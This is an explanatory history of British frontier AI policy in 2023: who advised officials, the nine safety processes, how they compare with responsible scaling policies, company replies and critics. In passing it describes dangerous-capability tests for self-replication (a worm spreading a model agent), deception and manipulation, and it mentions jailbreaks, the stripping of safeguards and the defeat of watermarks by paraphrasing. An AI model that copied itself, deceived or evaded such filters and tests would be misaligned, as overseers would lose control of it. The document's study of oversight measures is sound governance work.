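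Christiano reviewed the government's discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, published just before the summit. The AI Safety Institute later called its publication an "unusual decision", meant to ground the talks in evidence. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government's later response to the white paper consultation, credited the science department and the Government Office for Science with producing the research reports for the summit. Christiano's review shows that he helped check the official description of the danger, but not that he helped choose the remedies, although his seat on the advisory board would have let him comment on them.

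The July commitments are another possible source for the nine processes. Six of the nine match them, and the White House had consulted Britain while preparing them. Officials could have started from the American text, which the companies had already accepted, and asked CLTR and others to fill in the detail. This would explain most of the document even if officials had no direct contact with the people who made the spring proposals. It would not explain the other three processes, so British advisers could have made the most difference there.

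By the four grades set out at the start, the evidence is strongest for CLTR, which claims to have helped with the drafting. Citations and acknowledgements support a role for Whittlestone and Clark in the white paper, for Rajkumar in the government's investment and for Christiano in the risk paper. GovAI's memos and secondments fall between these grades. The only evidence that Hogarth's essay had an influence is its timing.

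### The dispute over capture

The best-known account of these connections is Laurie Clarke's September 2023 report for Politico, *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. Clarke linked the prime minister's new interest in catastrophic risk to people associated with effective altruism. Critics of the government's direction included Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Jack Stilgoe of University College London and Luke Kemp, who had studied existential risk at Cambridge. Aitken has argued that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI already does. Kemp's criticism shows that people can take catastrophic risk seriously and still object to who is advising the government about it.

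Critics who say the government was captured make two different charges. One is that AI companies steered it towards distant dangers and away from rules that would cost them money. The other is that a movement with rich donors did the steering. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) made the second charge, declaring that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". It argued that wealthy donors such as Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud, had bought respectability for fringe beliefs.

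Parts of Spiked's explanation are true. Open Philanthropy funded both GovAI and RAND, and in 2023 GovAI still operated under Effective Ventures, a charity closely tied to the effective altruism movement. But Spiked does not explain how the money changed a decision. The taskforce existed before Hogarth was appointed, and its board included three security officials who had their own reasons to worry about cyber-attacks and biological weapons. If the movement had controlled policy, its members would presumably also have got more of what they wanted. The October text, for example, did not include the licences Muehlhauser favoured.

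The charge against the companies rests on different evidence. Sunak first publicly mentioned existential threats in a joint statement with three chief executives. The taskforce then depended on those companies for access to their models, and it hired people from DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Hogarth answered that Britain needed expert testers of its own, because otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework". He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, and the department applied its usual conflict-of-interest rules to other appointments. Those measures address private financial gain but can do little about a shared outlook, which was what many of the critics had in mind.

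The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argued that in 2023 concern about existential risk had often eclipsed a long list of material harms and drawn attention away from enforcing existing laws. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, cited Clarke's report for this, so the two are not independent evidence about London. Shortly before the summit, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government reported similar complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden" focus in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*. He still thought Sunak deserved credit for attempting to lead.

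The research centres were open about their efforts to advise officials. They defend those efforts by saying that governments were short of expertise and asked for help, and Hogarth's account of a department with a single AI researcher supports this. The shortage also made officials more dependent on whoever was ready to advise them. In 2023, a disproportionate number of the people with finished papers on frontier models came from GovAI, CLTR, the Alignment Research Center and the companies.

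Haydn Belfield, a CSER researcher, credits events more than lobbying for the government's interest in AI safety. He has a stake in the question, since he co-wrote the report on malicious uses that the white paper cited, but the timing supports him. ChatGPT had made AI a public subject, GPT-4 came out two weeks before the white paper, and the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement before Sunak announced his summit. Sunak was looking for a field in which Britain could lead, and he hardly needed a network of advisers to notice these events. CLTR's evidence on the white paper also listed heightened concern about "societal-scale risks" among the major developments since March.

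The weakness in Belfield's explanation is that campaigners created some of the events. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised the extinction statement and became one of the taskforce's partners in September. Hogarth's essay both made an argument and was itself one of the events. Public alarm probably better explains why Sunak wanted a policy on frontier AI, and the researchers' preparation probably better explains why testing became such a large part of it.

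## The UK's nine processes and the framework for conditional scaling

British officials could write a more demanding list than the White House did because no company had to agree to it. The nine processes they published on 27 October 2023 include thresholds for dangerous abilities, reports to the government before training, and detailed terms for outside testers, none of which the American companies had promised in July.

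### The government's account of its sources

The UK government put responsible capability scaling first and described the other eight processes as parts of it. It matched six of those eight to the July commitments and added the other two. The match is not exact, because officials seem to have merged the American promises on information sharing and public reports into one process, and they left out the promise to develop AI for problems such as climate change and cancer.

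Officials said the order of the nine processes did not reflect importance. But the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a press release of the same day, described capability scaling first. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, also singled it out when she reported to MPs on 9 November. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), she said she had been advocating it and often called it "a kind of smoke alarm for AI developers".

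AI companies already used some of the practices, and academics and civil society groups were still considering others. The UK government did not label which were which, so for most items a reader cannot tell whether officials had adopted a researcher's proposal or were describing what companies already did.

In the acknowledgements, officials thanked nine organisations and four Oxford academics for contributions such as commenting on drafts and suggesting practices. The organisations included the Alignment Research Center, GovAI and CLTR, as well as CSET and RAND, which Open Philanthropy had funded. They also included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the British Computer Society, so the advice did not all come from one circle. CLTR's inclusion confirms its claim to have helped with the text, although officials did not say who contributed to which passage. Officials also showed the document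 to the companies that were publishing safety policies.

### The seven practices

Responsible capability scaling is the British name for an RSP-style framework, in which a company ties further development to safeguards. The UK government divided it into seven practices.

1. Assess the risks before developing or deploying a model, and keep monitoring them. The company uses test results, the record of earlier models, expert advice and audits of training data. It considers unlikely but severe harms, and the model's potential benefits. An assessment before training matters because even an unreleased model can leak. A major change, such as giving the model new tools, could call for a new assessment.
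2. Specify risk thresholds in advance. The company decides what level of risk it will not accept and turns this into observations specific enough that different observers would agree on whether the model has crossed the line. Because tests will miss some dangers, it may also consider expert forecasts and unexpected behaviour. It can set lower "buffer" thresholds that trigger action early.
3. Commit in advance to safeguards at each threshold. The company takes certain further steps only if the safeguards are in place, and then assesses the risk that remains. It tells the government when a model reaches a threshold and again before deployment.
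4. Fit the safeguards to the stage of development. Continued training, internal use, public release, access to the internet and publication of the weights carry different risks. The company tries small or reversible releases before large or irreversible ones.
5. Prepare to pause. The company gets ready to stop training or reduce access to a released model if it reaches a threshold without the agreed safeguards. It may warn customers that this could happen and plan for the disruption.
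6. Share the details with governments and other AI companies. These include the types of test, the expertise behind them and the people responsible for each stage, with some protection for commercial secrets.
7. Set up internal accountability and outside verification. The board may approve the policy, named people may answer for key decisions, and independent auditors may check that the company does what it said.

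For the remaining risk, officials suggested asking whether the company had reduced it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", a test that British safety regulators use. Because this test concerns the effort a company can reasonably make, a company could pass it with a model that was still very dangerous if nobody knew a practicable way to make the model safer.

### How the framework compares with the first RSPs

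Anthropic (2023) put its first responsible scaling policy (RSP) into effect on 19 September, and METR, then called ARC Evals, published its general paper on RSPs a week later. Anthropic's policy works out the details for one company, so it is more useful than METR's paper for identifying what the British framework left unspecified.

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model reaches ASL-3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows early signs of replicating itself in the laboratory. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage,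 directly caused by a model. The UK government gave fraud as an example of a risk that might need a threshold, so its framework could also apply to much smaller harms.

Anthropic's threshold for self-replication comes close to the British ideal of a threshold that different observers would interpret the same way. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, including building a simple worm that spreads a language-model agent to poorly secured machines and adding a feature to open-source software. It estimated that each would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries, and it reaches the threshold if it passes at least half of the tasks, or three of the five. The tasks were placeholders, but an outsider could run them and count the results.

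Anthropic had no such count for biological or cyber misuse. It was still working with experts to define a substantial increase in risk, and it acknowledged that people disagreed even about which threats to prepare for. Even with advice from ARC Evals, it had set a testable threshold for only one of its two main dangers. Officials who wanted testable thresholds for every serious risk were asking for something that no developer had yet published.

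The UK government and Anthropic also defined their thresholds differently. The UK used the risk that remains after existing safeguards, so a better filter could keep a model below a threshold. Anthropic used what a model could do after further work costing less than 1% of the original training, because a thief could cheaply remove safeguards trained into the model. Anthropic's rule is safer where theft is the main worry. The British rule makes more sense for models that only the developer can run, though officials also warned that merely possessing some models could be dangerous.

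A model can also pass a dangerous level between two tests, which officials called overshooting. The UK government recommended deliberately low thresholds but gave no figures. Anthropic said it would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It aimed for its tests to give a warning sixfold below the dangerous level.

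Suppose a model would trigger the warning test at 100 units of effective compute and become dangerous at 600. If the company tests it at 99 units, it shows no warning sign, but the next test comes no later than 396 units. That is about two-thirds of the dangerous amount, so training can continue for a while during the evaluation. This works only if the sixfold margin is real. Anthropic had aimed for this margin but had not demonstrated it, and it admitted that nobody could truly put an upper limit on a generative model's abilities.

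Anthropic also named its ASL-3 safeguards in advance. Before training such a model, it would make its security strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights, and that a state could do so only at significant expense. It would deploy the model only if world-class experts had tried and failed to get it to help cause a catastrophe, probably spending many dozens of hours on each subject. It left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define the tests for that level before first training an ASL-3 model. The British framework has the same structure but leaves the contents to each company.

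The UK processes and Anthropic's policy differ most on pausing. The UK government asked only for preparations to pause, while Anthropic committed itself to pause training whenever it lacked the safeguards for the next level. It would then analyse the risk, and if it decided that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one and continue, but only after updating the policy with its board's approval. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

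Anthropic's promise had an exception, and METR's scheme had one for a developer facing reckless competitors. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with its own AI, but it would consult governments first. The British list has no such exception, but companies hardly need one because the listed processes are only suggestions.

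The British list was stronger on outside verification. It suggested external audits and telling the government for any threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on its own staff and governing bodies. An employee would report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees, and the company would publish test results where possible. Anthropic mentioned external audits only in its early sketch of ASL-4, and its procedure for a model that triggers a threshold did not include telling the government.

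### The order of events

Anthropic's policy and METR's paper both came out before the British list, but neither date settles how the idea reached London.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 September | The government names ARC Evals as a partner of its taskforce |
| 19 September | Anthropic's policy takes effect |
| 26 September | ARC Evals publishes its paper on RSPs |
| September, day unknown | Donelan asks companies for their safety policies |
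| 5 October | Anthropic dates its reply |
| 27 October | The government publishes the nine processes |

The UK government had settled on the nine subjects by early October. It had asked the companies to describe their policies in nine areas, and Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) has nearly the same headings as the published processes, in the same order. Responsible capability scaling was therefore on the officials' list at least 22 days before publication, and probably when Donelan made her request.

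Anthropic published before ARC Evals, but in announcing its policy it credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. In the policy itself, Anthropic also mentioned the influence of "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States. Anthropic therefore knew something of British thinking by 19 September, and the company and the officials may have influenced each other.

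Officials did not need to wait for either publication, because the taskforce already had ARC Evals as a partner and Paul Christiano as an adviser. On the day Anthropic's policy took effect, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) described the summit plans without mentioning a request to companies. Donelan may have made the request later that month, though a minister could also have left an earlier request out of a general update.

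Anthropic and the government also shared some advisers. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice and developed its security plans with the team behind a forthcoming RAND report on protecting weights. The British acknowledgements list both RAND and the Alignment Research Center, which still housed ARC Evals. Similarities between the two texts could therefore come from this shared advice, even if no official had read Anthropic's policy.

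There is good evidence that the British framework came from Christiano's group, better than for any part of the July commitments. The idea is distinctive, Anthropic publicly credited ARC Evals, and the government itself acknowledged the Alignment Research Center. Karnofsky had expressed the same idea in February, in his sentence with two blanks. It is less clear whether the idea reached officials directly, through Anthropic, or both. The date of Donelan's request would not settle this, because officials could have heard of the framework before anyone published it.

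### A model that nears a cyber threshold

An invented company, Calder, can show how the seven practices would work together. Calder tests its models' hacking ability on 40 practice computer networks. Its current model breaks into four of them without human help.

Before training a much larger model, Calder assesses the risk. Its security staff expect the new model to break into 8 to 25 networks. They note that defenders could use the same ability to find and repair weaknesses, but treat a rise in cyber-attacks as a serious possibility.

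Calder then sets its threshold at 20 networks, because its advisers think a model at that level would let an unskilled criminal do the work of a trained team. It sets a buffer at 10. It also writes down the time limit, tools and number of attempts, so that an outside tester with the same records would reach the same score.

Next, the developer commits to safeguards. At 10 networks, it will move the weights to a more secure system. At 20, it will not continue training or release the model until it has a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks and a way to check customers' identities.

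Halfway through training, the model breaks into 12 networks. Calder moves the weights before it continues training, since a thief could use even an unfinished model. It plans to release the model in stages, starting with a few security firms it has vetted. It decides not to publish the weights, because it could never withdraw them.

At a later checkpoint the model breaks into 21 networks, and the filter is not ready. Calder stops the training run. Calder had warned customers that the new model might arrive late, so they keep using the old one.

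Calder tells the government that the model has reached the threshold and names the safeguards it plans to add. It explains its testing methods to other AI companies but withholds details that would help attackers. When the filter is ready, testers still get past it in 3 of 100 attempts. Calder assesses the remaining risk and reports to the government again before releasing anything.

The board approved the policy in advance and put one executive in charge of the decision to resume training. An outside auditor checks the records to confirm that training stopped and did not resume until the filter had passed its tests.

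Calder could also follow the framework much less faithfully. After the score of 21, it could decide that its threshold was too cautious and raise it to 30. The UK government expected companies to refine their thresholds as the science improved, and it did not require outside approval for the change. Calder could also argue that its model adds little danger because a competitor's model already breaks into 25 networks. Anthropic had ruled out this argument for itself by excluding other companies' language models from its baseline, but UK officials set no baseline. They also set no standard for the 3 attempts in 100, so Calder would decide whether that was good enough, and the officials it informed would have no power to overrule it.

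### Tests and outside testers

The process on model evaluations and red teaming is the closest to what Shevlane and colleagues proposed in May. The UK government recommended the same sequence of tests before, during and after training, and suggested that companies choose the checkpoints in advance. In July the companies had promised tests only for major public releases.

The British list of dangers is also longer, covering five of the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues wanted tested, compared with three in the July commitments. Officials named hacking, weapons, deception and manipulation as dangerous capabilities, and added self-replication under another heading. They did not name political strategy, long-range planning, AI development or situational awareness, but said their examples were not exhaustive.

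The government's phrase for self-replication, "autonomous replication and adaptation", is Kinniment and colleagues' own term. They worked with the Alignment Research Center, which officials thanked, so the phrase is good evidence that the Center's research influenced the text. The government was less careful when it gave self-replication, which is an ability, as an example of a controllability issue, which is a tendency. A model might be able to copy itself but never try, so testers would need one experiment to see whether it can and another to see whether it does so unprompted.

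The terms for outside evaluators are the part of the list that goes furthest beyond the July text, under which each company only had to draw on independent experts. The UK government suggested that companies give evaluators:

- enough time, and more of it as models become riskier or harder to evaluate;
- a secure way to fine-tune the model;
- versions of the model without its safety training or filters;
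- related models of different sizes, so that evaluators can predict what a larger one would do;
- access to the other parts of the finished product, such as filters and plug-ins, where possible.

Fine-tuning and versions without safeguards are both meant to show what a thief could get from the model after removing its refusals. These terms would have fixed a weakness in the Alignment Research Center's test of GPT-4, the best-known outside test of the time.

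More access also creates a security problem, because any copy of the model outside the company could be stolen. The UK government therefore advised companies to keep the weights on their own systems unless the evaluators' security was good enough, and to provide access through interfaces that prevent copying. A company could still let evaluators fine-tune the model through such an interface if it provided the computers. This is a sensible compromise, but it makes evaluators dependent on equipment controlled by the company they are testing.

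Officials wanted evaluators to be as independent and free of conflicts of interest as possible, but did not say who should choose or pay them. They also wanted evaluators to share their findings, except where this could cause substantial harm, reveal proprietary information or damage competition. A company could stretch the last two exceptions to cover an embarrassing result. In a nine-country survey that the UK Government released the same day, support for the principle of having independent experts test powerful AI ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore.

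### Reports to the government before and during training

In July the companies had promised only to work with governments as appropriate. The UK government now suggested reports at three points in the life of a frontier model.

Before training, the company would tell the relevant authority what kind of model it planned to build, what data it would use, the maximum computing power, and where and from whom it would get that power. It would predict the model's dangerous capabilities, provide evidence from smaller models that the full run would be safe enough, and "justify why the training run does not impose unacceptable risk". During training, it would report results at each checkpoint, including any unexpected dangerous ability. At release, the government would receive full details and the public a shorter version, without commercial secrets or information that could help attackers.

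Many of the specialists surveyed by Schuett and colleagues had favoured this notice, which goes further than the simple registration of large runs in their survey. With a report on Calder's model, officials would have known its expected hacking ability before training began, when the plan was still easy to change. They could also have compared Calder's forecast with the results.

Under the same process, companies would report security breaches, serious harms and near misses to the government, including the time and place, the parties affected and ways the incident could have been avoided. Some details could also go to other developers and the public. Unlike the reports Muehlhauser had wanted, these would be voluntary. The British list sets no deadline, except that companies should report the most serious incidents as soon as possible.

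Officials also admitted that the authority to receive these reports might not exist yet. The government was still considering which national or international bodies should do the work, so a willing company could not be sure where to send a sensitive plan for its next model. The government had too few specialists to judge such a plan, though the taskforce was hiring.

### The remaining six processes

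The security process contains eight groups of measures, most of them general advice on protecting computer systems, suppliers and buildings. The UK government listed model weights as assets to protect, along with data, prompts and records of a model's dangerous abilities. It told companies to consider hostile states and terrorists, which goes beyond the July standard of protecting a trade secret against insiders. Staff would have background checks suited to their jobs, and a board member would be responsible for security. But the government did not say which attackers the protection had to stop, whereas Anthropic had done so for ASL-3.

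The process for reporting vulnerabilities also covers misalignment, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and bias. The government pointed out that ordinary bug bounties do not fully suit AI. A software company can usually fix a flaw before publishing it, but developers may not know how to fix a flaw in a model, so publishing it could help attackers for a long time. The July commitments had encouraged bounties without discussing this problem.

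The British list covers more types of AI-generated material than the American one, but its requests on labelling are weaker. In July, the companies promised to develop labels for sound and images but left out text, which the British list includes. A developer can watermark text by making the model slightly favour certain words, so that a detector can find the pattern in a long enough passage, but another AI model can remove the pattern by paraphrasing. The government therefore asked companies to research watermarks and explore databases of AI output.

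The research process lists ten topics, including interpretability, privacy, language models' tendency to make things up, and alignment, which the July text had not named. The UK government also asked companies to build tools that defend against harms from their own systems, such as detectors for AI-generated abuse images, and to have them ready by release. It added that companies might need to delay a release until the tools were ready, another conditional pause, this one placed among the research topics.

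Two processes, including the one on misuse, had no counterpart among the July promises. To prevent misuse, companies would filter both requests and answers, check customers' identities more strictly for riskier access, and reduce access for people who repeatedly try to get round the filters. They would also practise withdrawing a model quickly. Officials recognised that filters block legitimate questions and that monitoring reduces privacy, so they suggested appeals for users and regular checks for wrongly blocked requests. Most of these measures cannot work once a company has published a model's weights.

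Under the process on training data, companies would check data for dangerous material, such as information on making weapons, before training on it. They could remove this material or use some of it to teach the model to refuse related requests. They would also check the data that customers use for fine-tuning. Officials warned that a model might still work out what the company had removed. In the section on this process, they cited *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung and colleagues for the point that some data can make a model more dangerous, but they did not adopt the paper's proposals for registration, compulsory standards or licences.

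### The UK verdicts on the twelve proposals

Seven of the twelve proposals appear in the UK list with their main components, compared with two in the July commitments. The table uses the same verdicts as before, applied to the list's wording.

| Proposal | Nearest words in the UK list | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dangerous-capability evaluations | "Evaluate models for potential dangerous capabilities" | Kept |
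| 2. Outside evaluators with real access | "Give external evaluators sufficient time" | Kept |
| 3. Tests for self-replication and loss of control | "autonomous replication and adaptation" | Kept |
| 4. Capability thresholds with safeguards fixed in advance | "Pre-specify 'risk thresholds'" | Kept |
| 5. A pause if safeguards are missing | "Make preparations to pause" | Weakened |
| 6. Security for model weights | "terrorism or hostile state threats" | Kept |
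| 7. Notice to government before and during training | "Before training, share high-level model details" | Kept |
| 8. Incident reporting | "security or safety incidents or near-misses" | Kept |
| 9. Licensing | None | Dropped |
| 10. Tracking of chips and large computing clusters | None; "compute details" is closest | Dropped |
| 11. Alignment research | "Reliability and controllability (or 'alignment')" | Weakened |
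| 12. Agreements among developers to ease the race | "Share more limited information with other AI organisations" | Weakened |

The verdict on the security of model weights is generous. Officials told companies to plan for hostile states and to consider stronger protection as a model reaches higher thresholds, both of which go beyond ordinary business needs, but they left the level of protection to each company.

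The hardest point to judge is whether the UK processes ask companies to promise to pause. Under the practice on safeguards, a company commits to take "certain" steps only if the safeguards are in place. A company that applied this to training and release would have promised to pause if they were not. But the company chooses the steps, and the practice on pausing itself covers only preparations.

The government would learn where a company trained a particular model, but not who else held enough chips to train one, which chip tracking was meant to reveal. The processes mention alignment research but commit no money or staff to it. Developers would share lessons and some incident details, but this would not help two companies slow down together.

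### What the menu left out

Most of the individual practices are worded firmly. The UK government told companies to give evaluators time and to report near misses, though many of the details are qualified with "could" or "where possible". The introduction softens all of the practices. In it, officials called the list a potential menu and wrote that companies were best placed to decide which measures applied to them, and that some measures might prove infeasible or undesirable. Donelan described the list to MPs as "a catalogue of the possible policies", according to Parallel Parliament.

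Companies can usefully adopt some of these processes separately. A company can label its images without auditing its training data, and either measure does some good on its own. The seven scaling practices, however, depend on one another. A threshold with no safeguards attached is only a measurement, and a plan to pause has no trigger without a threshold. Yet a company could choose only the risk assessment and the board approval and still say that it was following the government's framework.

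The language on pausing left out the most. Calder could complete its preparations by writing to its customers and drawing up a contingency plan, then continue training when the model reached the threshold. The UK Government went further in its press release and said that companies would state in advance the level of danger at which they would "slow or, in fact, pause their work". Before the summit, Donelan said she expected some agreement with companies on capability scaling, according to AJ Bell's *UK tech secretary aims for deal over AI safety ‘smoke alarm’*. She evidently saw the list as a starting point for negotiation.

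Officials had good reasons for some of their caution. Nobody had tried most of these measures on a dangerous model, and a detailed rule could have locked in a bad test, which Karnofsky had worried about governments doing. Officials also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. But uncertainty about the right threshold does not explain why they did not recommend that a company pause at the threshold it had chosen itself.

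Licensing is the clearest omission from the British list. The report before training resembles a licence application, since the company describes its plan and argues that it is safe. But the company can start training the same day it sends the report, whereas Muehlhauser's proposal would have let an official refuse. Legal limits explain this omission less well than they did for the White House commitments, because the UK government could have proposed a law for later. In March it had said that regulating foundation models was premature, and the list is consistent with that view.

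The list also lacks an independent judgement of risk. Outsiders may test the model, inspect the data and audit the company's procedures, and companies may consult them on thresholds. But the company still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, weighing it against benefits that include its own. An auditor could confirm that Calder had fully followed its policy and still have no say in whether 3 successful attacks in 100 were too many.

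## Company replies, critics and the summit, October to November 2023

On 27 October 2023, the day the British government published its nine processes, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published accounts of their own safety policies. Inflection followed later. The companies were answering a September request from the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, which was organised under nine headings, but officials had also shown them a version of the finished list. Their replies are good evidence of how much of the moderate programme each company would accept when a government asked for it but could not compel it.

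### Answers on capability scaling

The companies' replies differed most on responsible capability scaling. Anthropic already had a policy in effect, with thresholds and a promise to pause, while no other company had published one.

OpenAI accepted the idea under a different name. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, a new team would write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". In its reply to the UK government, OpenAI (2023) said it avoided the word "scaling" because a model's abilities can increase dramatically without a significant increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. This is a good reason not to tie safeguards to the size of a training run. But Anthropic's policy already counted improvements in method when measuring training effort, so the two companies differed less than the names suggest.

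OpenAI's October reply listed the risks it would track (cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical and biological threats) but set no thresholds. The policy it published in December, the Preparedness Framework, made much firmer commitments. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), OpenAI would score each risk as low, medium, high or critical, deploy only models that scored medium or below, and stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical.

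Microsoft referred the UK government to OpenAI's unfinished policy. The two companies already had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models above an agreed capability threshold before release, and OpenAI named GPT-4 as the first eligible deployment. The board did not decide whether to train a model, so it could not have caused the kind of pause during development that the moderates wanted. Microsoft (2023) also repeated its July support for licensing, which neither government had included in its list, and wanted it coordinated globally.

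Google DeepMind (2023) described a scheme it was still exploring for placing planned models in risk categories. The scheme would compare a model's predicted performance with that of earlier models and add a margin for error. During training, staff would check that the model was not greatly exceeding the prediction. Afterwards they would apply the safeguards for its category, and an expert committee would have to review any request to relax them. A strength of the scheme is that it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants fewer safeguards. However, Google DeepMind had not settled the categories and did not promise to stop training if safeguards were missing. It thought the models of the time were unlikely to need these methods.

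Meta was the most resistant. Meta (2023) wrote about its decade of safety research and its July commitments under the heading on scaling, and thought the commitments struck a "reasonable balance" between present concerns and future risks. It offered no thresholds and no plan to write any. Its answer on security largely repeated its July promise, which covered only unreleased weights. Its answer on monitoring for misuse referred the government to the previous answer, which described ways for users to report problems and defended open release. Meta argued that thousands of outside contributors could find and fix risks more quickly, though it accepted that some models were unsuitable for open release.

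Meta did not openly refuse any of the requests, but Matthew Gray, who read the replies for MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, described Meta as "fighting the brief at several points". The disagreement was substantive, because Meta could not have fully followed the process on misuse without reconsidering how it released Llama 2's weights. Meta and Amazon both eventually published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

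### Testing and reporting

The companies agreed more about tests. OpenAI reported that its red teamers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. GPT-4 sometimes shortened the research by several hours without loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the model was not enough on its own to let someone build a weapon, but that it made public but hard-to-find information easier to collect. Google DeepMind was developing tests for biosecurity, manipulation, cybersecurity and autonomous replication. Meta had also tested whether Llama 2 could help with weapons, and said it had found only marginal risks and mitigated them. That is less reassuring for a model with open weights, since a version of Llama 2 without safeguards appeared within a day of release.

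OpenAI also said that a working group in the Frontier Model Forum was designing a way for developers to tell one another confidentially about dangerous capabilities, including self-replication and deception. This plan was more specific than the July promise to join a forum, and closer to the cooperation that Karnofsky had proposed. But developers would still report to one another, not to a regulator.

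### The Cambridge review

Fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, soon scored the replies against the government's list. Their review appeared on the website of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. For each of the list's 42 practices, a company received two points if it met the practice, one if it might have, and none if it failed to. At least two people checked each score. The group converted the totals, out of a possible 84, into percentages and letter grades.

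| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | F | Security of weights; preventing misuse |

The broad ranking is more reliable than the exact scores. Meeting one more practice in full would have added 2.4 percentage points, enough to put OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Anthropic seems to have lost points partly because it misread the questions about data as covering only data from its users. The companies had also written their replies before the list was public, and Anthropic had sent its answers three weeks earlier.

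Some results don't depend on small differences. No company invited outsiders to examine its training data or showed that it was ready to withdraw a model quickly after severe misuse. None did particularly well at sharing information with the government, which fits the spring survey, where company staff were much less keen on notifying a state body than on testing. Every company met the practice of conducting safety research, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that its wording was too vague.

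The scoring also gave every practice the same weight, so a promise to pause counted no more than a minor administrative practice. Seven of the 42 practices belong to capability scaling, and a company could have ignored all seven, met the rest and scored 83%, slightly more than Anthropic. The score is therefore a poor measure of whether a company would hold back a dangerous model.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues compared the companies' written policies with the government's list. They did not assess whether a company that followed the whole list would be safe, or check whether the companies did what they had written. They called the list "best practice", although the UK Government had said on the day it came out that nobody had yet established best practices for frontier AI. Gray thought careful evaluation would have to look at companies' track records, because written answers gave reviewers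 little to compare. For example, one company offered at most $15,000 for a reported bug and another $20,000, but reviewers could learn almost nothing about safety from that difference.

Gray and his colleague Nate Soares made their own rankings based on the quality of the policies. Soares put Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI, while Gray thought the two were about equal. Both placed OpenAI well above Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although the Cambridge scorers had seen almost no difference among those three companies. All three rankings put Meta last. Gray marked Microsoft down partly because he thought it never mentioned biological risks, but a copy of its reply archived in October 2024 includes a promise to test for dangerous capabilities related to biosecurity.

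### Soares and Campos against responsible scaling

Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had studied AI alignment for many years and become very pessimistic about it. He thought most of the government's requests were reasonable, but would have given every company an F. "There is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now," he wrote, because he thought any work towards smarter-than-human AI carried an unacceptable risk. He wanted an indefinite pause and saw only a faint hope of making alignment tractable in the coming decades.

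Soares still thought it useful for companies to name conditions under which they would pause, as a first step towards stopping altogether. But he objected that the most careful companies kept building stronger systems by default, unless certain warning signs appeared. He wanted them to hold off unless they could show a pressing need to continue. Under his rule, a missed warning sign would do much less damage, since a company would not continue merely because its tests had found nothing.

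Soares also thought the government had failed to ask for independent risk assessments, which left each company to judge its own remaining danger. He proposed a panel of independent actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers. They would estimate the danger each company posed, separately from the value of its products, and governments could use the estimates to decide whether to let it continue. In theory, the company would pay a premium to everyone it put at risk.

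This proposal directly addresses the company's conflict of interest, but it would be hard to carry out. Actuaries usually work from records of past losses, and no such records exist for AI catastrophes. Their estimates would depend heavily on which experts they believed, and Soares wanted actuaries who already appreciated the danger of extinction. A panel chosen on that basis would have trouble persuading people who disagreed with him. Governments would still learn something from an outside estimate that they could not learn from a company's assurances, especially if the actuaries disagreed and had to explain why.

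Soares also asked what governments would do if tests showed that the leading companies could not continue safely while smaller groups were close behind. The British list covers a single company's plans for pausing and does not address this situation. His own answer required measures that officials had left out, such as monitoring chips and limiting computing power, and he also wanted to stop the development of better chips. Soares rejected the moderates' main strategy, but he prioritized chip tracking, which Muehlhauser had proposed in April and the moderates had abandoned.

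Alignment researchers argued at length about responsible scaling policies (RSPs) on online forums. AI Alignment Forum's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), a collection of posts, includes "RSPs are pauses done right" by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. Siméon Campos, who worked on AI risk management, in effect replied with "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". He argued that RSPs left out steps that are standard in other industries, starting with deciding how much risk is tolerable. He also thought the name overstated what the policies could do.

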